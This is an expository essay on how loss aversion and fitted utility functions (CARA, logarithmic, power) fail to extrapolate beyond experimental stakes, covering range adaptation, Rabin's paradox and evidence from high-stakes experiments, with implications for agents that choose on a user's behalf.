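Walasek and Stewart accepted the criticism in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*. They pointed out that the groups had still accepted very different proportions of those shared gambles, in the predicted direction. The range changed people's choices, but λ could not show whether it did so by changing how people weighed losses.

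Two different habits can look alike. Suppose Ann requires a gain twice as large as the loss, while Ben requires the gain to exceed the loss by $10. Ann is loss-averse, while Ben gives gains and losses equal weight but is generally reluctant to gamble. When the possible loss is $10, both require a gain of $20. When the loss is $1,000, Ann requires $2,000 and Ben requires $1,010. They would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with losses close to $10, but an agent that used Ann's formula to act for Ben would turn down many gambles he would want.

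Researchers usually add a bias term to the formula to capture habits like Ben's. Walasek and Stewart found in simulations that accept-or-reject choices do not reliably separate this term from λ, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. They also randomly split a large set of choices collected by other researchers into halves and fitted λ to each half. People with a middling λ in one half could rank among the most or the least loss-averse in the other. Random inconsistency in people's answers explained only part of this. The larger cause was that the formula is slightly wrong, and its errors change with the gambles in each half.

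The original paper's title was too strong, but the correction offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to extrapolate. André and de Langhe's argument implies that a λ is specific to the set of gambles used to estimate it. Walasek and Stewart ask what use the parameter has if that is true.

### Adaptation in neurons and in learning

Recordings from single neurons show a similar scaling. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (2005), Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz showed monkeys pictures that each predicted one of two amounts of juice. Dopamine neurons fired more when the larger amount arrived, and that response was about the same size whether the two amounts were close together or far apart. In *Range-Adapting Representation of Economic Value in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2009), Padoa-Schioppa recorded from a region at the front of the brain while monkeys chose between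 juices. Neurons there responded less to each additional unit of value when the range of values was wider.

A neuron can fire only so fast, so if it used one fixed scale for everything from a drop of juice to a full meal, its firing rate would barely differ between one small reward and another. Scaling avoids this problem, but it also means that the same firing rate can represent different amounts of reward. A designer who reads a value from such a neuron therefore also needs to know what else was on offer.

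Testing only a narrow range of rewards complicates attempts to measure utility in the brain. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Economic Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) estimated two monkeys' utility functions from their choices between gambles and sure amounts of juice. The curves bent upwards for small amounts, where the monkeys sought risk, and downwards for larger ones, where they avoided it. Dopamine neurons responded more strongly to unexpected juice at amounts where the curve was steeper. This is some of the best evidence that a utility function fitted to choices corresponds to a signal in the brain. But the whole curve, including the change from risk-seeking to risk aversion, covered little more than a millilitre of juice, so the monkeys' choices do not show where it would bend if the range extended to a litre.

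People who learn values by experience also adapt, which can mislead them in a new setting. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) had participants learn about pairs of symbols by trying them. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one gave 10 points 25% of the time. Another pair had the same probabilities but gave only 1 point. Participants later chose between symbols from different pairs.

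The key choice after learning was between the worse symbol from the 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the 1-point pair, worth 0.75. A participant who had scaled each pair to its own range would remember these values as 0.25 and 0.75, and would choose the wrong symbol. Many participants made this mistake. When the task was easier to learn, they performed better during learning but made the mistake more often afterwards.

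This means that consistent choices within one range don't guarantee that the fitted reward values apply in another. Participants' choices in the other range can be wrong by their own standards, since they were trying to collect points.

### Loss aversion from planning near ruin

The surroundings could also make an agent cautious. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that an agent with no built-in loss aversion can act cautiously because it plans ahead and some losses are permanent.

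Chen's agent has a stock of units, and if the stock reaches zero, the game ends with a penalty. At each step it chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In one example, the safe action adds 1 unit, while the risky action adds 24 with a probability of 65% and removes 30 otherwise. The risky action gains 5.1 units on average, so an agent that looked only at the next step would always take it. An agent that plans ahead chooses the safe action whenever it has fewer than 30 units, because a single loss would end the game and all future earnings.

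When every option loses units on average, the agent does the opposite and gambles when it is close to ruin, because the safe action only delays ruin. People in prospect theory likewise avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Chen found these patterns across 495 versions of the game, and an agent that learned by trial and error behaved the same way.

Chen also calculates a counterpart of λ, the fall in the agent's expected future reward after a loss divided by the rise after a win. Consider a risky action whose win and loss are the same size. Far from zero, the threat of ruin still lowers the agent's expected future reward slightly. A win multiplies this shortfall by a number z, which is below 1, and a loss divides it by z. The fall after a loss is therefore proportional to 1/z − 1 and the rise after a win to 1 − z, which gives

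λ = (1/z − 1) / (1 − z) = 1/z

If p is the probability of winning and δ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, z is the solution below 1 of

δ × (p × z + (1 − p) / z) = 1

With p at 0.65 and δ at 0.95, z is 0.467 and λ is 2.14, close to the human estimates. But the match depends on the settings, as λ falls to 1.55 when p is 0.55 and rises to 4.34 when p is 0.8.

When the agent is far from ruin, the shortfall is tiny, so the agent takes the risky action every time, whatever the ratio. The 2.14 therefore also does not mean that the agent refuses gambles the way a loss-averse person does. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological parameter, and does not claim that human loss aversion arises this way. Losing $20 in a laboratory brings hardly anyone close to ruin, so the mechanism could explain people's choices there only if they carried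 over a habit of caution from settings where losses are more dangerous.

If they do, a designer who copies λ into an agent's reward may count the same danger twice. For Chen's agent with the safe gain of 1 unit, multiplying losses by 2.25 lowers the risky action's average score from 5.1 to −8.0, so the agent never takes it. Below 30 units this changes nothing, because the agent already chose the safe action. With a million units, ruin is unlikely, but the agent gives up 4.1 units on average at every step to avoid a danger its planning had already taken into account.

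The argument does not apply to people who simply find losses painful. They might want an agent to avoid losses even when there is no risk of ruin. We cannot tell from a fitted λ whether a person avoids losses because they are painful or because they could lead to ruin, and the right objective for the agent depends on which reason it is.

### What stays the same

Adaptation is only partial. Walasek and Stewart offered participants gains of up to $60 and losses of up to $20. Complete adaptation would have produced a λ of 3, but they measured 2.28. In *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) found that neurons also adapted only partially to both the lowest and the highest value on offer. Some information about absolute value therefore survives a change of range.

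Walasek and Stewart suggest that people bring memories of everyday gains and losses into the laboratory. Bank accounts, for example, have more small debits than small credits, so a given sum ranks higher among a person's debits than among their credits. That would make people somewhat loss-averse in daily life, and could explain why weak loss aversion remained in the laboratory experiment when gains and losses both ranged up to $40. Some differences between people would also persist, because their finances differ in lasting ways. But a λ that comes from a person's past transactions might not suit an agent whose gains and losses follow a different pattern.

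The evidence on whether individual differences last is mixed. Walasek and Stewart cite a study by Glöckner and Pachur that found some stability in people's parameters over time, and one by Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer that found little. Walasek and Stewart later split Glöckner and Pachur's data into random halves. A developer who fitted λ to a single client's choices could easily get a different number by asking about different gambles.

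## Why do formulas that agree inside the laboratory disagree outside it?

Even if a participant's answers never changed with the list of gambles, a designer would still have to choose a formula to fit them. Several formulas can match the same answers but assign very different values to amounts the experiment didn't include. Economists call choosing the wrong formula misspecification of the functional form. An example with one participant, one gamble and three formulas shows how large the resulting error can be.

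### Three formulas for one answer

Suppose a participant values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38. One formula that fits is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx)

The parameter α sets how quickly extra money loses its worth, and utility never rises above 1. "Absolute" refers to a property of the formula: adding the same sum to every outcome never changes a choice. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through this gamble with α at 0.01 per dollar. The term exp(−αx) is 0.368 for $100 and 1 for nothing, so its average is 0.684, and

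certainty equivalent = −(1 / 0.01) × ln(0.684) = $38

A power function, u(x) = x^m, fits equally well. The utility of $38 must be half the utility of $100, so 0.38^m = 0.5 and m ≈ 0.716. Economists call this form constant relative risk aversion because multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes a choice.

The logarithm is older than either. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, traces it to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who argued that extra money matters in proportion to what a person already has. The formula is u(x) = ln(W + x), where W is background wealth. If the gamble is worth $38, then

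(W + 38)² = W × (W + 100)

which gives a W of 1,444 / 24, or about $60.

Now change the prize and keep the parameters. For $50, CARA gives −100 × ln(0.803) = $21.91, because exp(−0.5) is 0.607 and its average with 1 is 0.803. The logarithm gives √(60.17 × 110.17) − 60.17 = $21.25. The power function always gives 38% of the prize, which is $19.00. The same calculations for larger prizes produce this table:

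| Even chance of | CARA | Logarithm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $21.91 | $21.25 | $19.00 |
| $100 | $38 | $38 | $38 |
| $200 | $57 | $65 | $76 |
| $1,000 | $69 | $192 | $380 |
| $10,000 | $69 | $718 | $3,800 |
| $1 million | $69 | $7,697 | $380,000 |

Under CARA, the gamble's value levels off at $69 because utility cannot exceed 1. When the prize is large, winning has a utility of almost 1, so the gamble has a utility of 0.5, and the sure amount with that utility is 100 × ln(2), or $69.31. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but each doubling of wealth adds only a fixed amount of utility. Under the power function, each doubling of the prize multiplies its utility by 1.64.

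CARA gives the highest value of the three formulas at $50 and the lowest at every prize above $100, so the small differences inside the range do not predict the direction of the large ones outside it. An agent choosing between $100,000 and the coin flip for $1 million would take the coin flip under the power function and the $100,000 under the other two formulas. Some researchers recommend building CARA's ceiling into artificial agents, but whether people's utility has a ceiling is a separate question.

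### How many choices would settle it?

For coin flips with prizes up to $100, the CARA, logarithmic and power formulas never differ by more than $3. Changing the probability does not separate them much better. For a 10% chance of $100, CARA gives $6.53, the logarithm $6.19 and the power function $4.02.

People's answers vary by more than that. Stott lists eight papers in which participants faced the same choice between gambles more than once, and they typically changed their answer between 10% and 30% of the time. To see what this means for the $50 coin flip, take the usual noise term and apply it to the dollar gap between the flip's certainty equivalent, CE, and the sure amount on offer, s:

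P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(CE − s) / 3))

With this much noise, a participant offered $5 less than the coin flip is worth to them takes the flip 84% of the time. If asked twice, they give different answers 27% of the time, which is within the range Stott reports.

The most informative question offers a sure amount halfway between the two predictions, $21.58. If CARA is right, the participant takes the gamble 52.7% of the time, and if the logarithm is right, 47.3%. To identify the right formula with a 5% chance of error, an experimenter needs roughly

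(1.645 / 0.055)² ≈ 900 choices

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The answer is sensitive to the noise. It falls to about 400 if the 3 in the formula becomes a 2, and rises to 2,500 if it becomes a 5. Telling the power function from the logarithm takes only about 76 choices, because those predictions are $2.25 apart.

The estimate of 900 is also too low, because it treats the $38 as exact. CARA with an α of 0.0122 gives $21.25 for the $50 gamble, as the logarithm does, and $35.61 rather than $38 for the $100 gamble. An error of about $2.40 in the original measurement would therefore account for the whole difference between the two formulas.

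At $10,000, the formulas differ by $649. If the noise stays the same in dollars, or grows in proportion to the amounts the participant is comparing, one choice between the gamble and a sure $220 distinguishes the formulas with more than 99% confidence. One choice outside the range can therefore provide as much evidence as hundreds inside it. Even if the noise grows in proportion to the prize, so that the 3 becomes 600, fewer than 40 choices are enough to tell the formulas apart.

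Some differences between formulas would remain no matter how many choices were observed inside the range. For example, a utility curve could follow the logarithm with a W of $60 up to $100 and stay constant above that. No choice among prizes of $100 or less can distinguish this curve from the ordinary logarithm, but under it the coin flip for $1 million is worth $38 instead of $7,697.

Charles Manski, an econometrician, explains the general problem in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992). Larger samples reduce statistical problems but not identification problems, which remain even with an unlimited sample. Assuming that the curve is smooth does not help, because smoothness means only that nearby amounts have similar utilities, and the data do not show how close the amounts must be. Manski calls a model's failure outside the data "inherently not detectable". Researchers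 can judge which model is more plausible or collect new data at values where the models disagree.

### An experiment that raised the stakes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, collected such data. Their participants made ten choices between a safe gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A person who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe gamble four times. Participants chose it 5.2 times on average, and CARA with an α of 0.2 predicts five.

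Holt and Laury then multiplied every payoff by 20 and paid the winnings in cash. At these stakes, the same CARA formula predicts nine safe choices, while a power function predicts no change. Participants averaged 6.0 safe choices, and a smaller group averaged 7.2 when payoffs were 90 times the original. Each formula could describe choices at one level of stakes, but both failed when the stakes changed.

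Critics pointed out that participants always faced the small payoffs first, which could have affected their later choices. Holt and Laury's 2005 follow-up, also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave each person only one level of payoffs. The average number of safe choices still rose from 5.7 to 6.7 with larger payoffs when the money was real, but barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7, when it was imaginary. Asking people to imagine large sums may therefore not show how they would choose if the money were real.

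A hybrid formula fitted most of the 2002 data well:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a × x^(1 − r))) / a

The power-expo utility function becomes CARA when r is 0 and approaches a power function as a approaches 0. Holt and Laury estimated an r of 0.269 and an a of 0.029, which avoid absurd predictions for payoffs of up to several hundred dollars. But utility is still bounded, so the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $1 million and nothing is (0.693 / 0.029)^(1 / 0.731), or about $77. The experiment raised the highest payoff used to fit the formula from $3.85 to $346.50, and beyond that, predictions again depend on the choice of formula.

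### What a confidence interval leaves out

The confidence interval that researchers usually report around a fitted parameter shows only how imprecise the estimate is if the formula is right. An extrapolation can also be inaccurate because the formula is wrong or lacks a variable that never changed during the experiment.

With the noise assumed above, 36 choices close to the participant's switching point would locate the $38 with a standard error of $1. The 95% interval would run from $36 to $40. Each formula turns that interval into its own range for the coin flip for $1 million:

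| Formula | 95% interval for the parameter | Value of the $1 million coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| CARA | α from 0.0082 to 0.0118 | $59 to $84 |
| Logarithm | W from $46 to $80 | $6,800 to $8,900 |
| Power | m from 0.68 to 0.76 | $360,000 to $400,000 |

None of the ranges in the last column overlap. Collecting 3,600 choices instead of 36 would make each range about a tenth as wide, so a designer who had fitted only one formula would be more confident in an answer that could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Exponential and hyperbolic discounting similarly diverge as delays grow.

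Engineers who fit computer models to physical systems have a way of representing this error. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) describes an approach that adds a term, δ(x), for the gap between the model and reality:

observation = model(x) + δ(x) + noise

When a formula is fitted to human choices, a term δ can represent the difference between a person's true certainty equivalent and the formula's. Including δ changes what the data imply about the formula's parameter, because the parameter no longer has to account for every misfit. An experiment with prizes up to $100 can show that δ is small in that range, but its size at $1 million depends on what the researcher assumes.

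Errors in the utility function also harm predictions more than errors in the noise term. In a simulation in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026), a moderately wrong noise formula hardly affected predictions for new cases, provided the utility formula was right. Most of the loss in accuracy came from leaving a nonlinear term out of the utility formula.

A missing variable is harder to notice because it need not spoil the fit at all. Suppose a person's real objective is

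value = u(x) − c × L

where L is what other people lose and c is how much the person minds. In an ordinary gambling task nobody else loses anything, so L is always 0, and a c of 0 fits exactly as well as a c of 10. An agent that uses the fitted u alone behaves as if c were 0, even when its choices cost other people money.

*Haavelmo's epistemology for an inexact science* (Boumans, 2014) describes how the economist Trygve Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is what it would do if it changed, from its factual influence, which is what it did in the data at hand. Other people's losses have no factual influence on a solitary gambler in a laboratory, however large their potential influence is. Even when a factor does vary, the data may not isolate its effect. If larger prizes always came with longer odds, for instance, the data could not separate the effect of the prizes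 from that of the odds without further assumptions, a problem Manski calls functional dependence.

Wealth raises a similar difficulty. The $60 used for W in the logarithm is the number that bends the curve enough to match the participant's answer, not the participant's real wealth. A person with $20,000 in savings and logarithmic utility over all of it would value the coin flip for $100 at $49.94. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general theorem about what caution like the participant's over small sums implies for large ones. The fit doesn't show how W should change if the participant became rich.

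Holt and Laury could check the effect of a small change in wealth, because 46 of their participants won $77 partway through the session. When they returned to the small gambles, 21 made the same number of safe choices as before, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. That is some evidence that a windfall of this size doesn't matter, but an agent that manages a person's savings would deal with far larger changes.

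Laboratory experiments also usually leave out irreversible losses. Participants can gamble again afterward however much they lose, so a formula fitted to their choices has no term for a loss as final as the ruin that Chen's agent planned around.

### What a good fit does establish

Inside the fitted range, the choice of formula matters little. For a $70 coin flip that the participant had never seen, CARA would predict $29.00, the logarithm $28.33 and the power function $26.60. A designer whose agent only faces such gambles could use any of the three. Manski notes that predictions of this kind need very weak assumptions, because a researcher can average the answers to similar questions without using a formula.

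A fit can also rule formulas out. Stott gave 96 people 90 choices each and compared 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory, which combined different value functions, weighting functions and noise terms. Earlier studies disagreed about whether power or exponential value functions fit better. In this experiment the power function fit better, and straight lines and quadratic curves fit badly. Even with more than 8,600 choices, Stott could not reject seven of the versions.

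The winning form's exponent differed widely between studies. Stott's median was 0.19, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88. This may be partly due to Stott's unusually optimistic fitted weighting function. Stott's gambles also displayed prizes of up to £40,000 but paid at most £5, so it is hard to say which stakes the exponent describes.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that formulas capture something general. It fits several methods to certainty equivalents from one group of participants and tests them on another, using 44 groups from 14 papers. Within a single group, a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, predicted better than cumulative prospect theory in 38 of the 44 cases. Between groups, the random forest's errors could be much larger than prospect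 theory's. As a multiple of the lowest error any of the methods could achieve on the new group, the 95th percentile of error was 6.42 for the random forest and 2.62 for prospect theory.

The advantage depended on a change in the gambles. When Andrews and colleagues restricted the comparison to 30 groups that had answered nearly identical questions in different countries, the methods transferred about equally well. They explain this with an example in which a person values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree fitted only to this answer predicts $3 for every gamble, even one with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10. A power function fitted to the same answer predicts a sensible figure for that gamble, just under $11.

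This is an argument for using a formula from economics instead of a flexible curve. But Andrews and colleagues tested transfer from one set of experimental gambles to another, and their main calculation assumes that both sets come from the same population of experiments. They also point out that the gambles used for fitting can be unrepresentative no matter how many answers a researcher collects.

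### When theory can narrow the choice

A designer can sometimes choose a formula on principle. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) notes that the exponential family, with the straight line as its limit, is the only one with constant absolute risk aversion. The power family, with the logarithm as its limit, is the only one with constant relative risk aversion. A designer who is sure that adding a fixed sum to every outcome should never change a choice must therefore use the exponential form. But the principle must hold at the stakes the agent will face, and participants' choices may not support it. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as payoffs grew, which contradicts constant relative risk aversion even for payoffs up to a few hundred dollars.

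With noise added, a formula can also predict that a more risk-averse person will gamble more often. One example is a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or $20. With CARA and a noise term that multiplies the difference in utility by 50, a person with an α of 0.1 takes the gamble 8% of the time. A far more risk-averse person, with an α of 0.3, takes it 48% of the time. For the second person, even $20 gives nearly the maximum utility, so the two options have almost the same utility and the choice is nearly random.

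*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that CARA and constant relative risk aversion both produce such reversals under a wide range of noise formulas. The paper derives a condition for avoiding them, which also rules out the hybrid family that Holt and Laury used. It proposes other families that meet the condition, including some built from sums of exponentials or sums of powers. The condition narrows the list of formulas suitable for fitting noisy choices, but a family can meet it and still have the wrong shape at $1 million.

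A researcher can also assume less and accept a range of answers. Manski (2026) recommends this approach, called partial identification, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, and warns against "wishful extrapolation", which relies on assumptions that nobody can defend. For the participant who answered $38, a researcher might assume only that more money is never worse and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The coin flip for $50 must then be worth between $13 and $25, but the coin flip for $1 million could be worth anything from $38 to $499,988.

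## What happens as the stakes grow?

One answer about a $100 prize may reveal little about a $1 million prize, but a pattern of answers can reveal much more. Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) assumes that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. It proves that a person who always turns down one slightly favourable small bet must then also turn down large bets that almost everyone would accept.

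The theorem applies to expected-utility theory in its usual form, where a person has one utility function over total wealth and chooses the option with the highest average utility.

### From a $100 loss to a $1,000 loss

Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would refuse it at any level of wealth, w. The gain then adds no more utility than the loss takes away:

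u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a short proof of what follows. Marginal utility, u′, is the utility that one more dollar adds. Since it never rises with wealth, each of the 110 dollars gained adds at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars lost takes away at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

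These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, and the person refuses the bet at every level, so each extra $210 cuts marginal utility to at most 10/11 of its previous value. After an extra $2,100, a dollar adds at most 39% as much utility as it does now. After an extra $21,000, it adds less than a ten-thousandth as much.

If one dollar at today's marginal utility is the unit, no gain, however large, can be worth more than

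210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

Losses compound in the other direction, because each further $210 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $210 before it. A loss of $1,680, which is eight steps, costs at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402

The person must therefore refuse any coin flip that could lose $1,680, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

Smaller steps bring the loss down to $1,000, the figure usually quoted from Rabin. Let r be the utility of the last $100 the person owns. A gain of $110 adds at most r, and each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, so all possible gains together add at most 11r. The first two losses of $100 each lower utility by at least r. Each later $100 loss lowers it by at least as much as the previous loss plus a tenth of the one before that. Ten losses, or $1,000 in total, therefore lower utility by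 at least 14r, which is more than any prize can add.

CARA agents make the same choices about bets at every level of wealth, so they illustrate the theorem well. With α at 0.00091 per dollar, a CARA agent only just refuses the $110 bet, but it also refuses every coin flip that could lose $762 or more, however large the prize.

Nobody can check a person's choices at every level of wealth, but Rabin's argument also works over a limited range. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) quotes his example of a person who refuses the small bet at all wealth levels up to $300,000. At $290,000, this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. The value of an extra dollar falls with each $110 of added wealth, about 90 times over the last $10,000 of the range. By $300,000, an extra dollar is worth at most about a five-thousandth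 of what it was worth at $290,000. If we measure both outcomes by the value of a dollar at $290,000, the $12 million gain is worth at most about $3,500, while the $2,000 loss is equivalent to losing at least $4,800.

Safra and Segal shortened the range further. If a person refuses the small bet over a range of only $20,000, then at the bottom of that range they must refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. They must also refuse to pay four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, which is worth $100 on average. The result is much weaker if the refused bet is barely favourable. A person who refuses to risk $100 for $101 over the same range must refuse a coin flip for $10 million only when the possible loss is about $3.7 million, and many people would refuse that anyway.

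### Refusals at different levels of wealth

In *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility* (2006), Palacios-Huerta and Serrano defend expected utility theory by questioning whether people refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth. Refusing it over such a range requires a minimum curvature in the utility function. They compare that minimum with estimates of relative risk aversion, which measures curvature in proportion to wealth, and conclude that the paradox arises only for values of relative risk aversion that the evidence doesn't support.

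The logarithm, whose coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, shows how the defence works. A person with logarithmic utility over total wealth refuses the small bet only if

(w − 100) × (w + 110) < w²

which means only if they own less than $1,100. With a coefficient of 2, the limit is $2,200. Anyone richer accepts the bet, and marginal utility stops falling so fast. To refuse it at $40,000, a person would need a coefficient of about 36, whereas economists commonly use values between 1 and 3.

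Safra and Segal reply that the defence is less convincing when a range of $20,000 to $40,000 is enough to produce absurd results. The defence also doesn't explain why many people refuse small favourable bets, which most would accept if their utility functions had ordinary curvature. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, and 88% refused. Zeif and Yechiam's participants were much more willing to accept small bets, so the refusals depend partly on how experimenters present the choice.

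A direct test has to offer the same person the same gamble at different levels of wealth. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) did this with 590 students in Atlanta. Each student made 28 choices between a sure amount, from $15 to $135, and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. For example, a student could keep $15 or take an even chance of $7 or $25. In another choice, the student could keep $135 or take an even chance of $127 or $145. Both gambles had a possible loss of $8 and a possible gain of $10.

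The estimated probability of choosing the sure amount fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135, crossing 50% at about $60. Harrison and colleagues concluded that Rabin's premise was false for these students. But the result is also hard to explain with utility over total wealth. The students presumably had different amounts of wealth, so there is no obvious reason for most of their utility functions to become closer to linear over the same $120 increase. They may have found $8 less important next to $135 than next to $15.

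Cox and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2013, in experiments that Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise. Most of 41 German students preferred a sure amount to a coin flip that would lower it by €100 or raise it by €110, at six sure amounts from €3,000 to €110,000. The students had only a small chance of playing these choices for real, through an arrangement with a casino, and Harrison and colleagues object that the wealth was practically hypothetical. In India, most of another 30 students refused to risk losing 20 rupees to gain 30, at levels from 100 to 6,000 rupees; a day's pay there was 50 rupees. Rabin's premise therefore seems to hold over a substantial range for some people but not everyone.

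### Measuring changes instead of total wealth

Cox and Sadiraj accept Rabin's arithmetic but argue that it applies to only one version of expected-utility theory. The theory's axioms don't specify whether outcomes are levels of wealth or changes in wealth, which they call income. They give this example of a utility function for a change y:

u(y) = y^0.9 if y is 1 or more

u(y) = 0.9y + 0.1 if y is less than 1

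A person with this function needs a possible gain of at least $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100, so they refuse the $110 bet at any level of wealth. But they accept an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412. The cuts no longer compound, because refusals at every level of wealth depend on the same stretch of the curve, from −100 to +110, rather than on a new stretch at each higher level, as in Rabin's version.

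Bleichrodt and colleagues regard this as a major departure from the traditional theory. A utility function over changes needs a reference point, as in prospect theory, and somebody has to decide when that point moves, which matters for an agent that makes many choices. If the reference point resets before each offer, the agent refuses the $110 bet every time. Over 10,000 independent offers, it gives up $50,000 on average, even though accepting them all would carry only about a one-in-a-million chance of a net loss.

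### What loss aversion repairs

Rabin suspected that loss aversion explains why people refuse small bets. If λ is 2 and there is no other curvature, a person always requires a gain twice the size of the loss, so refusing the $110 bet no longer implies refusing a chance at millions.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this explanation against two others, curved utility and distorted probabilities. They found no curvature in the students' utility for these small amounts. To remove the effect of probability weighting, they measured each student's weights and adjusted the chance of winning so that the gain and the loss carried equal weight. The average adjusted chance was 52%, almost the same as before, and 87% of students still refused.

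Bleichrodt and colleagues then described the same final amounts in two ways. In one, students first received some money and could then keep it or risk losing €10 to gain €11. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing. In the first case, 78% of students chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second. That difference supports loss aversion, but most students were still cautious when they could not lose anything. The researchers expected some caution to remain, because people tend to underweight the chance of the larger gain.

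Risk aversion over gains can also produce a paradox, and λ has no effect there. Cox and Sadiraj consider a person who prefers any sure amount above $75 to a 50-50 chance of $75 less or $110 more. Under prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, this person must also prefer $6,000 for certain to a 50-50 chance of $4,000 or any larger sum, even a billion dollars. Cox and Sadiraj do not claim that people have such preferences. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters avoid the paradox, because a person with those parameters accepts the $75/$110 gamble once the sure amount passes about $180.

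Some rival theories still assume that people judge outcomes by total wealth, but change how people combine outcomes with probabilities. Safra and Segal proved similar results for several of these theories, provided that caution changes in a regular way from one gamble to another. Theories with a kink at the person's current wealth, which has the same effect as loss aversion, can avoid these results. In one example, the person refuses to risk $100 for any gain below $200 but accepts every bet whose gain is more than twice its loss.

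An agent that considers all of its user's finances faces a further difficulty, because most people already carry background risks, such as an uncertain income. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) proved in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that with plausible background risks, no theory, including prospect theory, can combine refusing small gambles, taking background risk into account, and respecting stochastic dominance. Respecting stochastic dominance means never choosing an option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount.

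Loss aversion therefore describes people's choices well because they tend to judge each gamble separately from everything else they own. A designer who wants an agent to consider a user's whole position, and never to pick a plainly worse option, has to give up the caution about small bets. Bleichrodt and colleagues similarly conclude from the paradox that people should be close to risk neutral when stakes are small.

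### Choices worth a month's income

Rabin's theorem shows that one kind of extrapolation leads to absurd choices, but it cannot show what people do when large sums are at stake. *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2017) describes a thought experiment that the economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952. Most people would probably prefer a 10% chance of $10 to a sure $1, but few would turn down a sure $1 million for a 10% chance of $10 million.

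Tversky and Kahneman's formula cannot reproduce this change. With their median parameters, the certainty equivalent is $1.48 for the first gamble and $1.48 million for the second. An agent that used the formula to choose for its user would turn down a sure $1 million and take the second gamble.

Testing Markowitz's idea is expensive, so researchers have often worked where wages are low. Hans Binswanger offered people in rural India stakes of up to a month's average income. Relative risk aversion rose with the stakes in his experiment and in Kachelmeier and Shehata's in Beijing, meaning that people valued a gamble at a smaller fraction of its prize when the prize was large. Kachelmeier and Shehata also found that stakes mattered more when the chance of winning was small. Holt and Laury's American participants also became more cautious as real payoffs grew.

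Contestants on television game shows, where prizes reach a million dollars, also become more cautious as the amounts grow. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) review this evidence in *Rationality on the rise* and doubt that the level of caution on these shows is typical. Contestants get one chance at a fortune and have to decide quickly in front of a large audience. Estimates suggest that contestants are fairly tolerant of risk overall, so a designer who fitted a utility function to their choices could get an unusually bold agent.

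### Which parameter moves?

If people become more cautious as the stakes grow, a designer needs to know which part of the formula to change. Fehr-Duda and colleagues ran an experiment in Beijing in 2005 to find out. In it, 153 students valued 28 gambles with gains and 28 matching gambles with losses by choosing between each gamble and 20 sure amounts. Half the gambles had stakes of 4 to 55 yuan ($0.48 to $6.60), and the rest had stakes of 65 to 950 yuan ($7.80 to $114). Probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%.

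Each student played one small-stakes choice and one large-stakes choice, drawn at random, for real money. Students earned about 323 yuan on average, when a typical student had about 700 yuan a month to spend. For gambles with possible losses, the experimenters first gave students enough money to cover the worst outcome.

Students became more cautious about gains as the stakes rose, but their choices about losses showed no consistent change. Fehr-Duda and colleagues then fitted a version of prospect theory with a power value function and this weighting function:

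w(p) = d × p^γ / (d × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

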